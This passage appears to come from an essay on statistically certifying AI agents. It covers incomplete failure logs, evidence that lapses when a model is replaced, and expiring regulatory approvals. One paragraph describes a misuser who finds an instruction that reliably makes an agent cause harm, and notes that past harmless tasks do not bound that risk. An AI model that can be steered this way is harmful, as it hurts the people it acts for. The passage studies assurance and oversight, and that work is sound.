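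Salako and Muhammad study logs that leave out details. In one of their examples, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, braking twice without need and missing a danger twice. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor cannot tell this case from one with four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They assume that the labels are right and leave wrong labels for others to model.

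Developers also replace their models often, and the record of an old version applies to a new or repaired one only by assumption. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a bad fix can increase a program's unreliability without limit, so confidence in the fix has to come from another long run without failure. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving vehicle's old record can help in new conditions. In its example, an assessor starts 80% confident in the vehicle and 90% confident that it does no worse in the new area than in the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, her confidence in the vehicle is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it only to about 90%, and further old evidence adds almost nothing because the 90% assumption then sets the limit.

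When an opponent adapts, past tasks no longer bound the chance of future harm. The gambler's test allows the chance of harm to vary from task to task, but then rejecting the claim that every task has at least a 1% chance of harm shows only that some past tasks had a smaller chance. A person trying to misuse an agent chooses tasks deliberately instead of drawing them at random. If, after a million harmless tasks, he finds an instruction that makes the agent cause harm every time, those tasks were still accurate evidence about other people's requests, but they did not bound the chance of harm from his.

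A deliberate search for failures, like the audit by Zhou and colleagues, is closer to what such an opponent does, but it gives little information about how often ordinary users are harmed. The known way to handle an opponent with a certificate is to require the drift condition for every action he could take, as Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan did for the demand on a water tank. That means listing all his options, and an agent that reads arbitrary text gives him endless options.

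### Approval that expires

Rushby and colleagues think that aviation regulators in practice do not seek guarantees about an unlimited future. An aircraft type may make 10^8 or 10^9 flights in its lifetime, and no test programme can support a prediction that far ahead. But when the type enters service, a regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad describe a later version of this approach, which Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving vehicles. At each stage of deployment, the assessor calculates a conservative estimate of the chance of failure-free operation over a finite "confidence horizon", which can lengthen as safe driving accumulates.

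An AI agent could get time-limited approval in the same way, for a fixed number of tasks and a single version of the model. If an agent has completed a million tasks without harm and the risk of harm must stay at 1%, Littlewood and Strigini's rule allows another 10,101 tasks, and the betting test with α = 5% allows about 3,350. A product that handles a million tasks a day would use up the larger allowance in a quarter of an hour. When a regulator wants the risk this low, the approval is of little use without strong evidence from the system's design as well. For milder harms a regulator might accept a 50% risk, which allows another million tasks under Littlewood and Strigini's rule.

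Renewal limits the risk in each period but not the total. If each renewal allows another 1% risk, each period is about 1% longer than the one before. After 69 renewals the record has doubled, and by the same rule the chance that harm has occurred by then is 50%. A regulator who wants to keep the total risk at 1% can approve at most 10,101 further tasks, whether in one period or several.

Expiry is still useful because it forces someone to look again. The agent stops by default when the evidence is out of date, and nobody has to prove first that it has become dangerous. Renewal should depend on a record that comes from the current version in its current use and ends early enough for late discoveries to surface. If a six-month approval had run out at the end of June 2026 and the regulator had finalized the record that day, the Medicare break-in would have been counted as a harmless run.

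Anytime-valid tests suit this arrangement. While the model version stays the same, the gambler can carry her wealth over between periods, and the regulator can check it on any day without waiting for the deadline. The gambler can use a second account to bet that harm is more frequent than the approval assumed, which lets the regulator withdraw the approval early. When the developer replaces the model, both accounts reset to 1.

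In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested that society could set less strict requirements for some systems when they first enter service. They thought it would be more honest to treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk than to claim more than the technical evidence can prove.
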